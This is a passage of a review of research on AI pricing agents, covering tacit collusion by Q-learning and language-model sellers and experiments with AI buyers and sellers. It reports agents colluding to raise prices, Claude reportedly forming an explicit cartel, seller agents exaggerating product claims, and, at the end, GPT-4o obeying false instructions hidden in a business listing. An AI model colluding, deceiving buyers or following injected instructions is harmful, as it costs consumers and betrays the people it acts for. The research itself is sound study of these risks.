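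Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and found that the programs learned to hold back without communicating. They identify two mechanisms. The first is a price-trigger strategy. The programs cannot see one another's orders, but they can see the price. If it moves further than it would if all of them were holding back, they trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profits, and then return to restraint. This works only when noise trading is limited and prices do not already reflect information too closely. With a lot of noise trading, a jump in the price is weak evidence that another program caused it.

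The other mechanism is a learning bias that all the programs share, and it persists even when noise trading is heavy. In a noisy market, a large order sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the program repeats the order and later results correct the estimate. All the programs become too cautious, and their joint profits rise even though none of them is punishing the others.

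The two mechanisms closely match the two sides of the pricing dispute, but here both operate, under different conditions. In a workshop discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) asks whether the programs' behavior fits the equilibria that theory predicts. One candidate is the price-trigger equilibrium, and the other is an experience-based equilibrium, in which traders are right about the choices they keep making but may be wrong about the ones they have abandoned.

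Other investors bear the cost. Dou and colleagues find that prices can become less informative and markets less liquid, which makes it harder to trade without moving the price. In later work, the three economists find that agents that plan ahead build up price bubbles and then unwind them.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word collusion. He writes that colluding means having a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet according to the Wharton paper's abstract there is no agreement, communication or intent. For the price-trigger strategy, this is mostly a disagreement about vocabulary, since tacit collusion needs no agreement. The objection is stronger for the shared learning bias, which involves no punishment and so would not count as collusion even under the definition Calvano and colleagues use. The harm to prices and liquidity does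 not depend on whether either mechanism is called collusion.

### Learning time, new rivals and changing demand

For most shops, a program that began with no knowledge would learn too slowly to be useful. At one price change a minute, 850,000 rounds take about 19 months, and at one an hour they take 97 years. However, profits in the Calvano simulations started to rise well before the programs had finished learning, and trading programs can complete millions of rounds in days or hours.

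Den Boer and colleagues also point out that with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, profits earned after the first 165 rounds add less than 0.1 percent to the total value of a firm's profits, so the firm would have no reason to care about collusion that arrives hundreds of thousands of rounds later. During those first 165 rounds, the programs set prices almost entirely at random. They earn more than competitive profits only because most of the prices on the list are above the competitive price. When the list was centered on that price, random pricing earned 22 percent less than competitive pricing.

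A shop that reprices every minute would have a discount factor much closer to 1, so a horizon of 165 rounds is not realistic for it. But Q-learning works less well at such values. In the two-price market, the share of runs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell toward zero as the discount factor approached 1.

Firms could avoid the slow start by training their programs in a simulation before using them. To test how well such training carries over, Calvano and colleagues took programs that had learned to collude and paired them with new partners that had been trained against other programs. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The recovery still took thousands of rounds, and demand was the same as in training. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, whose work den Boer and colleagues summarize, found that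 collusion broke down when programs moved from a training environment to a different market. These tests also provide little evidence about how trained programs would behave against an untrained rival or a person setting prices by hand.

Entry weakened collusion more than any other change Calvano and colleagues tried. When an extra seller came and went at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds at a time, the index fell below 0.60. Punishments became mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable share of cases. But the extra seller was another Q-learning program that had been learning in that market all along. A real entrant might use different software and have a reason to undercut everyone until it had found customers.

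Random swings in total demand had less effect, lowering the index from 0.85 to 0.80, or to 0.70 when the swings were larger. The sellers in that test could not see demand before setting their prices. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated sellers that could see it and found that their prices came to depend on the level of demand.

Lasting changes that affect only one firm may be a harder problem, and Calvano and colleagues left them for future research. If shop A's supplier lowers its price, A has a legitimate reason to charge less for kettles, but shop B sees only the lower price. If B retaliates, it starts a price war over a cost saving. If it does not, A can undercut B without being punished.

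## Experiments with language models that set prices

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models are already trained on large amounts of text, including textbook accounts of competition, so a firm can use one to set prices immediately. In experiments, their prices usually settle within a few hundred rounds, and sometimes within fifteen.

### Two shops run by GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a separate GPT-4 agent to set each shop's price in the two-seller market from the Calvano simulations. The competitive price in that market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. In each of 300 rounds, each agent received a prompt with its unit cost, a price ceiling, both shops' prices for up to 100 past rounds, and its own sales and profits. Each agent's top priority was to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". The prompt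 did not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival was also a computer program.

A language model does not remember earlier calls, so Fish and colleagues had each agent write down its plans and insights before setting a price, and they included these notes in its next prompt. An agent could record that a price of 1.80 had earned a good profit and that it would try 1.85 next. The agents could not see each other's notes, so they could affect each other only through prices.

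Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. The profit version tells the agent to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The volume version invites risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

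The researchers ran 21 markets with each wording. Under the volume wording, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price. Under the profit wording, prices were much higher, and in some markets they exceeded the monopoly price. The two shops' joint profit came close to what a monopolist would earn.

The reminder about lower prices gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit wording whether undercutting a rival usually sells more, the agents consistently answered yes. A shop owner comparing the two prompts would have little reason to expect such different prices, and asking the model would not reveal the problem, because ChatGPT replied that it would not help a seller collude.

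Fish and colleagues also added a statement to the volume wording that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In theory, impatient sellers should find it harder to keep prices high, but the average price in 12 markets was again 1.69, and the agents' notes were 1.8 times as likely to express worry about price wars. The added statement is a weak test of patience, however, because even a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers its profit sooner, and theory predicts that such a seller can easily sustain high prices.

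In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the profit wording and GPT-5.2, which was set to reason at length before each answer. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 earned less of the extra profit than GPT-4 had, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

### How much does fear of a price war explain?

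The plans that the GPT-4 agents wrote may help explain why prices stayed high. Of the roughly 88,000 sentences in those plans, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences raise prices or only accompany high ones, Fish and colleagues rewound each market to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked it for a price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038.

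So the notes affect prices, but the effect of 0.039 is small compared with the 0.22 gap between the competitive price and the average price under the volume wording. The test measured only one round at a time, and the effect might build up over many rounds.

Fish and colleagues also checked whether the agents retaliated against price cuts. Under the profit wording, when one shop's price was 10 cents lower, the other shop's next price was about 1 cent lower on average. Because each agent also tends to stay near its own last price, a lasting cut of 10 cents would eventually lower the rival's price by about 2 cents, which is a mild punishment. According to the demand formula, two patient sellers who expected reactions of this size would settle at about 1.56, far below the prices these agents reached. Either rivals react much more strongly to large cuts than to typical ones, or the agents kept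 prices high for some other reason, such as never discovering that a cut would be profitable.

### Dividing a market, and making a deal

Agents can also avoid competition by dividing a market between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms choose how much to produce of two goods, with prices falling as total output rose. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up making only its cheaper good. Some specialization is efficient, but output also fell, leaving customers with 73 percent of the surplus they would have had under competition. A full monopoly in each good would have left them with 67 percent.

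Neither firm went back into the market it had left. Under the experiment's formulas, a firm earning 1,800 a round as the only seller of one good could have earned another 200 by re-entering the market for the other, until its rival responded. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. But an agent that never tried re-entering may have missed the extra profit. Dividing the market was common across the six models they tested, but only a few models restricted output enough to harm customers.

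These agents could not talk to each other. Agents that can talk may make a deal instead of colluding tacitly. Futurism reported on a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which AI agents ran competing vending machines at the same location. Anthropic's model Claude formed a cartel through explicit agreement, raising the price of bottled water to 3 dollars.

Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents led to price coordination and sabotage, according to the Norwegian news report *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026). Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) predicts that agents will soon deal with one another much more often in markets and other shared systems, and says the effects at scale are still very uncertain.

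### Unequal patience, data and model size

Competing firms will rarely use identical agents with identical instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues studied which of these differences matter. Their model predicts that one impatient seller is enough to end high prices, and that a seller that cannot see its rival's prices is easier to undercut because it may not notice the price cut.

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions in the same two-seller market using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a freely available model that firms can run on their own computers. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one. They ran each pairing 10 times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping a run once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

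| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

Pairing models of different sizes hardly affected the price, although these pairs took more than twice as long to settle. In a typical run, the larger model held a fairly steady price early on and the smaller one gradually moved toward it. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program had a much larger effect. Those pairs never settled, and prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent if it was still learning.

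The result for unequal patience is weaker evidence about variety than it first appears, because replacing a patient agent with an impatient one makes the market less patient overall as well as making the sellers different. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents and at that level with two impatient ones. With one of each, prices were 10 percent above it, close to the 11 percent average of the two matched pairs. The data result is harder to interpret, because there was no comparison market in which neither agent could see its rival's prices.

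Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, or 57 percent above the competitive price. Unequal patience lowered this markup to 36 percent (a price of 2.00) and unequal data lowered it to 42 percent (2.09), but both prices were still above the monopoly price of 1.93. The drop to 2.00 even helped the sellers, since each earns 0.33 a round if both charge 2.00, compared with 0.24 if both charge 2.31.

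Keppo and colleagues also tested the original DeepSeek model in markets with more than two sellers, all of them patient. They report lifts of 36 percent with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. These figures all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 as the baseline, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table recalculates each lift from the market's own competitive price and adds the price index, the version of the collusion index based on price.

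| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Recalculated lift | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Prices still fall sharply from three sellers to five, but the five-seller price is further from the competitive level than the reported 3 percent suggests. The average price with five sellers was also higher than 1.51, because those markets never settled and 1.51 is the lowest seller's price in the final round. The three-seller price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for that market, but it is also a round number, so the agents may have chosen it without working out what a monopolist would charge.

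### Four sellers running four different models

Lee gave every agent the same instructions and data and varied only the model. The experiment used the cheapest model from each provider: Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's deepseek-flash. Lee switched off step-by-step reasoning or used its lowest setting. The agents set prices in the four-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and its own short notes.

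Lee tested eleven combinations, running each 20 times for 200 rounds and measuring the last 50. The customer index in the table is 1 when customers do as well as under competition and 0 when they do as badly as under a monopoly.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Customer index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
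| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

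The market with one of each model came close to competition, with a low index and a low price, unlike the overpriced all-GPT market. Customers did well in the markets that paired GPT with Claude or DeepSeek, partly because prices fell below cost in a few runs, which no real firm could keep up for long.

The results depended heavily on a model's opening price and on when it stopped adjusting. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both models then lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and hardly changed them afterward. The folk theorem leaves open how sellers who cannot talk arrive at the same price, and identical opening prices solve that problem. The shared price can be bad even for the sellers, however. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, all four firms stayed at 3.00, which the agents described in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although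 each firm earned less than half of its competitive profit at that price.

After round 30 in Lee's experiment, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. Claude agents did so only 18 percent of the time. If four Claude agents were each charging 1.91 and earning 0.19, one could raise its profit to 0.29 by cutting its price to 1.55, provided the others did not respond. They might respond more strongly to a cut that large, since Lee's figures count any undercut of a cent or more. If they did not, prices would be staying high because sellers rarely tried a cut, which would not meet the usual definition of tacit collusion.

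The weak response also determined which firms earned the most. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The Gemini firms captured 59 percent of the extra profit available to a cartel member, and the DeepSeek firms captured 87 percent. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and its followers sell more by charging slightly less. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. When a market had one agent from each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

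Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini to Claude or DeepSeek seemed to raise the index above the average of the two models' single-model markets, and adding Claude to DeepSeek seemed to lower it. None of these effects is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correcting for seven comparisons. The clearest drop came in the market with one of each model, and it is significant on a second test after the same correction.

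### How the agent's data changes its prices

Bichler and colleagues show that the same model can produce high or low prices depending on what information a firm gives it. Their main market has two sellers of identical goods that cost 0.10 to supply. Customers will pay up to 0.36, and all buy from the cheaper seller. Most of the standard learning algorithms learned to price competitively in this market. Even PPO, which is designed to maximize long-run profit, did so in five of its seven pairings, so looking ahead is not enough to produce high prices.

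Bichler and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to set prices for both shops in two set-ups. In the raw-record set-up, which follows Fish and colleagues, the agent chooses a price every round after receiving a list of up to 100 past rounds, including its rival's prices. In the summary set-up, the agent decides only every 25 rounds. It receives a table of recent sales and earnings at each of 21 possible prices, with no rival prices, and returns a probability for each price. Ordinary software then picks prices at random using those probabilities until the next decision.

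When both shops used the raw-record set-up, the average price was about 0.32 and customers kept 15 percent of the total gains from trade. When both used the summary set-up, the average price was about 0.11 and customers kept 95 percent.

To find out which differences mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the two-seller market with differentiated products. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent had to pick from a list of prices or return probabilities. Hiding the rival's prices cut the price index roughly in half, as did replacing the raw record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and a full summary set-up with a decision every 50 rounds brought it to 0.13. They ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

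The agents' notes suggest a reason. When agents see raw records and their rival's prices, 96 to 99 percent of their notes discuss the rival, for example by warning that it would answer a price cut with its own. When they see summaries and the rival's prices are hidden, only 3 to 6 percent do, and the agents mostly write about which prices have sold well. When goods are identical, a price above the rival's sells nothing, so an agent searching for prices that sell tends to lower its price. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple program that keeps most of its previous price probabilities, favors recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. It predicted the final prices of the agents given summaries with an average error of 0.02.

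Prices can stay high even when one seller cannot see its rival's prices. In single runs of 300 rounds, Bichler and colleagues matched a raw-record agent with an agent that received summaries but made a decision every round. When both could see rival prices, the market price in the last 100 rounds averaged 0.356, just below the ceiling. Hiding the rival's price from the summary agent lowered the average to 0.26, still far above cost. The summary agent could infer from its own sales that high prices were working, and it raised its price after its rival did.

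A firm might choose the summary set-up even though two shops using it end up competing. Against four standard learning algorithms, summary agents earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. The raw-record set-up is riskier. In one run, a learning algorithm that could see rival prices kept its price just below the raw-record agent's and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped charging its high price.

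### Why the studies disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, while Lee finds that mixing models does not lower prices in general. Much of the disagreement comes from their choice of comparison. Keppo and colleagues compare a pair of agents with unequal patience to two patient agents, the matched pair that prices highest. Lee compares a mixed market to the average of the markets where each of its models competes only with itself. By Lee's method, unequal patience had little effect with DeepSeek, as the mixed pair's price was close to the average of the two matched pairs. With GPT-5-mini, it was well above that average. By Keppo and colleagues' method, Lee's market with two Claude and two DeepSeek agents would look like a collapse, from 0.79 to 0.33.

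The studies also vary different things. An impatient agent is told to ignore the future, and an agent that can't see rival prices lacks information it would need to coordinate. Lee's agents all have the same goal and data. Lee's result agrees with an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. As Lee describes it, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Fish and colleagues likewise found high prices when one shop used the profit wording and the other used the volume wording. The shop with the volume wording charged less and earned more.

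Variety seems to help customers mainly when it brings in a seller that would have priced low anyway. Firms may have a reason to become that seller, since the DeepSeek agents earned more than the Gemini agents they competed with. If all four firms switched to DeepSeek for that reason, the result would be the all-DeepSeek market, where the index was 0.24. Lee did not test whether a firm would gain by switching models on its own.

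The results also conflict on how the number of sellers affects prices. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the price index fell to 0.42 with four sellers, but Lee's four Claude agents reached 0.80 on the same scale. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three raw-record agents repeatedly cut their prices and raised them again, while four settled at the highest possible price.

The choice of model could account for much of this. Lee's four DeepSeek agents had a price index of 0.24, so low prices with four sellers may reflect the DeepSeek models more than the number of sellers. But the designs also differ in other ways. Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model, stated a discount factor and showed up to 100 past rounds, while Lee minimized reasoning, gave no discount factor and showed 20. None of these studies varied both the model and the number of sellers, so they cannot show how many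 competitors a market would need to keep prices low.

### Small markets with passive buyers

These markets are much simpler than real ones, with two to five sellers, one or two products per firm and constant costs. Demand is fixed in most of them, although Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when demand varied slightly at random or one product was better than the other. Real shops also manage stock, sell many products and change prices at different times.

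Most of the agents ran on small or cheap models, partly because the experiments are expensive. A full run took Keppo and colleagues two to three days, and Lee's experiment required 176,000 model calls. Lee expects the ranking of the four cheap models to change as providers update them. There is less evidence on stronger models, and it does not clearly show that they compete. Besides the GPT-5.2 test, Bichler and colleagues ran single markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Without reasoning, two agents with different set-ups held the price at the ceiling and split the profit equally. With reasoning, the price stayed close to the ceiling, but one agent took 96 percent of the profit.

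The sellers also never face a new competitor. Entry could matter even more here than in the Calvano simulations if agents rarely respond to undercutting once their prices have settled. If four Claude agents stayed at 1.91, a fifth shop charging 1.55 would win 47 percent of customers under the demand formula.

Buyers are passive as well. A fixed formula divides them among the sellers based on that round's prices. They cannot bargain, wait for a better offer or use their own AI agents to search for one.

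## Experiments where AI agents both buy and sell

If customers use AI agents too, high prices should be hard to sustain. A person shopping for a kettle may look at two or three websites, but an agent could ask fifty shops for a price and go back to each with the best offer so far.

The four-seller market gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose shopping agents make customers readier to switch, so that the 0.25 in the demand formula falls to 0.10. The competitive price then drops from 1.33 to 1.13. Undercutting also becomes more tempting, because when three rivals charge the monopoly price, a seller's best price cut now raises its profit for the round from 0.21 to 0.53, rather than from 0.20 to 0.35. But the patience threshold rises only from 0.56 to 0.65, and firms that reprice daily still easily exceed it. The monopoly price also falls only to 1.93. Sellers that expect retaliation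 could therefore still keep prices high.

The argument also depends on the agents choosing well. Hadfield and Koh point out that systematic distortions in agents' purchases could change the shape of the demand curve. Sellers would then have a reason to compete on whatever influences the agents, which may not be price or quality.

### A simulated market for meals and repairs

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. One customer might want a plate of crispy flautas, which usually sells for about 11 dollars, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages restaurants to ask about menus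 and amenities, receives offers and pays for one.

An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the food, so a customer who pays 11 dollars for the flautas gains 11 dollars. If the restaurant has no live music, the order is worth nothing and the customer loses the 11 dollars. Bansal and colleagues add up these gains and losses to get total customer welfare.

Several models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible total when the market gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request. When agents had to write their own searches, the commercial models still did better than a shopper who knows every menu and price but no amenities and buys the cheapest match. Asking questions therefore helped by uncovering details that the listings left out.

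Longer lists of search results made customers worse off. As the limit rose from 3 results to 100, customer welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. According to Microsoft's summary of *Magentic Marketplace*, customer welfare also fell with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 1,700 to 1,350, even though it messaged over a hundred businesses.

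Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list contacts more businesses that don't suit the customer. Replies from those businesses give the agent more text to process and make early offers more likely to be poor, which matters because the agents usually accepted the first offer they received.

### The advantage of answering first

First-proposal bias is a buying agent's tendency to accept the first offer it receives, whatever arrives later. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested for it had this bias, choosing the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time. Microsoft gives these figures for five of the models:

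| Model | Chose first offer | Chose second offer | Chose third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13% | 7% |

Bansal and colleagues call this a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent, a ratio of 4.5. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 purchases. The leading models favored offers that arrived early but showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of the search results.

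Accepting the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but it gives sellers a reason to spend money on speed. Suppose three restaurants compete for 100 orders, each worth 5 dollars in profit, and the customers' agents choose as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The fastest restaurant earns about 433 dollars and the other two about 33 each. A slow restaurant gains 400 dollars if it buys a faster computer server and overtakes the leader, but almost nothing if it buys better ingredients, because its offers still arrive too late.

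The other restaurants have the same incentive to spend on speed. If the one that spends the most always answers first, they are in the contest that Hillman and Samet analyzed. The three would together spend an average of 400 dollars to win a 400-dollar advantage, and customers would get their offers a fraction of a second sooner. Traders pursuing latency arbitrage face a similar incentive. The remedy proposed for them is to collect offers for a short time before choosing one, which could also work here.

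Bansal and colleagues predict such a race but did not observe one. Their market was static, so a business that lost sales could not respond by becoming faster, cheaper or better. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether shopping agents push prices down.

### Sellers that adapt to AI buyers

A later experiment let sellers change what they claimed about their products. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets for real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. In each market, an AI buyer had 360 questions to answer and chose one of ten tools for each question, based only on short descriptions of the tools. AI sellers could rewrite these descriptions before each of 19 rounds, and their only instruction was to get their tool selected more often. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each question.

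All five models that acted as sellers added claims their tools could not meet. With four of them, the exaggeration was mild and buyers kept finding tools that worked. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools looked nearly identical. The buyers' success rate on the Amazon questions fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent they would have got by choosing at random.

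The buyers in these markets ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much newer than the models in Microsoft's experiment. Yet once the tools' descriptions looked alike, the buyers picked the first tool on the list 61 to 79 percent of the time. The sellers' rewriting had shifted sales among them without improving any tool, and tools that could answer almost nothing won a quarter to two fifths of the choices. In a rerun, adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return made the exaggeration mild, but a seller that profits from exaggeration has little reason to add it.

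The platform that ranks the products can make such problems worse. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and six sellers that all use Q-learning. The platform decides whether to rank products by quality or by how much sellers pay for prominence. Sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to word their listings. The shopping agent is a formula that favors products with high rankings, badges or manipulative descriptions.

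When only the platform learned, consumer surplus fell by 27.0 percent. When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, surplus rose by 9.6 percent, because the better sellers earned enough to promote themselves more. When the platform and sellers learned together, surplus fell by 37.1 percent, 19.7 percentage points more than the 17.4 percent loss predicted by adding the two separate effects. The platform had learned to rank by payment, so a poor product could buy the position where manipulative wording worked best. With an unbiased shopping agent, the extra loss from learning together fell to 0.7 percentage points.

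Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, but it is closer to wasteful escalation, since the sellers pay for prominence and their profits fall. It differs from tacit collusion on prices because prices in the simulation are fixed and nobody holds back for fear of how a rival will react. The size of the harm depends heavily on the formula, in which the bonus for the top position is almost nine times as large as the typical range of differences in quality and price. Affonso based it on tests of 2025 models, which chose products from the top half of a page 77 percent of the time.

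### When both sides bargain over price

Two other experiments let AI buyers and sellers determine the price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with AI agents in place of people. Each of 11 buyers knows the most it can pay, and each of 11 sellers knows the least it can accept. They take turns posting offers that everyone can see, and a trade happens when one side meets the other's price. In theory, there should be six trades at about 2.00. Smith's human traders reached an average price of 2.03 by the fifth round.

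| Model | Average price, round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.13 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.24 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.82 | 67% |

The agents did not consistently overcharge, and in the GPT-5.4 market the final price favored buyers. Missed trades caused the larger loss. GPT-5.4 agents averaged only two to four trades a round because they kept improving their offers by a cent instead of accepting the other side's price. Hadfield and Koh expected this kind of loss from tough bargaining agents.

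In the other experiment, buyers gave in too easily. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, used GPT-5 mini to trade solar power between ten households with a surplus and ten that needed electricity. Households that failed to trade bought from the grid at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour or sold to it at 10. Over 100 rounds, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18, which cut a buyer's saving from about 6 cents to 2. Lotfi and colleagues explain that sellers kept asking for slightly more and buyers kept agreeing, because even a small saving was better than none.

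Supply exactly matched demand, so any price between 10 and 20 cents would have cleared the market, though Lotfi and colleagues use the midpoint, 15 cents, as the equilibrium price. The drift to 18 cents shows that buying agents can accept steadily worse prices in repeated bargaining. It is weaker evidence about a market with spare supply, where a buyer could turn to another seller.

### Auctions for the right to answer

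A market's design can also remove the advantage of answering quickly. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt, and earns a reward that depends on the answer's quality. An agent's value for the prompt is the reward it expects minus its costs.

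Agents bid less than their true value to keep some profit, so the agent with the highest value can lose. Suppose agent A values an item at 10 dollars and agent B values it at 8. If A expects weak competition and bids 5 while B bids 6, B wins, and the market creates 8 dollars of value instead of 10. Such mistakes can leave the market with as little as about 63 percent of the value it could have created, or about 86.5 percent if the agents' values are statistically independent.

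Trivedi and colleagues found much smaller losses when they simulated auctions among 110 language models, using records of how well each model had answered more than 30,000 prompts. The auctions achieved 99.2 percent of the possible value, and 98.8 percent even when the researchers selected for wasteful bidding strategies. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average performance on that type achieved 89.4 percent.

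One condition that helps explain the gap is a competitive floor, which means that at least two bidders place a high value on the prompt. Suppose the second-highest value is always at least a fraction α of the average highest value. Competition between the top two then guarantees that fraction, and the auction also secures at least 63 percent of the remainder. With *e* equal to about 2.718, this gives

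$$\text{share of possible value} \ge \alpha + \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)(1-\alpha)$$

When α is 0.5, the minimum rises from 63 to 82 percent. In a test with four bidders, the loss was 5.1 percent when one strong general model faced three weaker ones, but only 0.8 percent in a similar group with two strong models. Under the other condition, one agent's value reveals little about another's once the type of prompt is known, and the minimum approaches 86.5 percent.

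These results show how much value the market creates but not how that value is divided. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so users gain nothing by definition. The bidders' strategies come from a calculation that treats each auction separately, which rules out the tacit collusion that could develop if the same agents met repeatedly.

### When each customer has a separate agent

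Customers also compete with one another, for example over tables or delivery slots. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves everyone with a team that has one agent per user. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. Nobody bought from competing sellers, so the results apply only to competition among customers.

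Separate agents generally did worse than a single agent, even when they could send messages. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single agent. In larger teams, many agents never acted, and no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most.

The group orders failed because the agent placing the order often checked out before reading its messages, which resembles first-proposal bias. When a user made a request, such as asking for only a side dish, that user's agent almost always passed it on, but the agent placing the order had read the message only 47 to 67 percent of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the block.

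Separate agents did not always do worse than a single agent. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. A single agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3 percent of the time.

### Which flaws fade as models improve

The models in Microsoft's market differed widely in how well they resisted crude manipulation. When a business hid false instructions in its description telling customers' agents to choose it, GPT-4o sent that business every payment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

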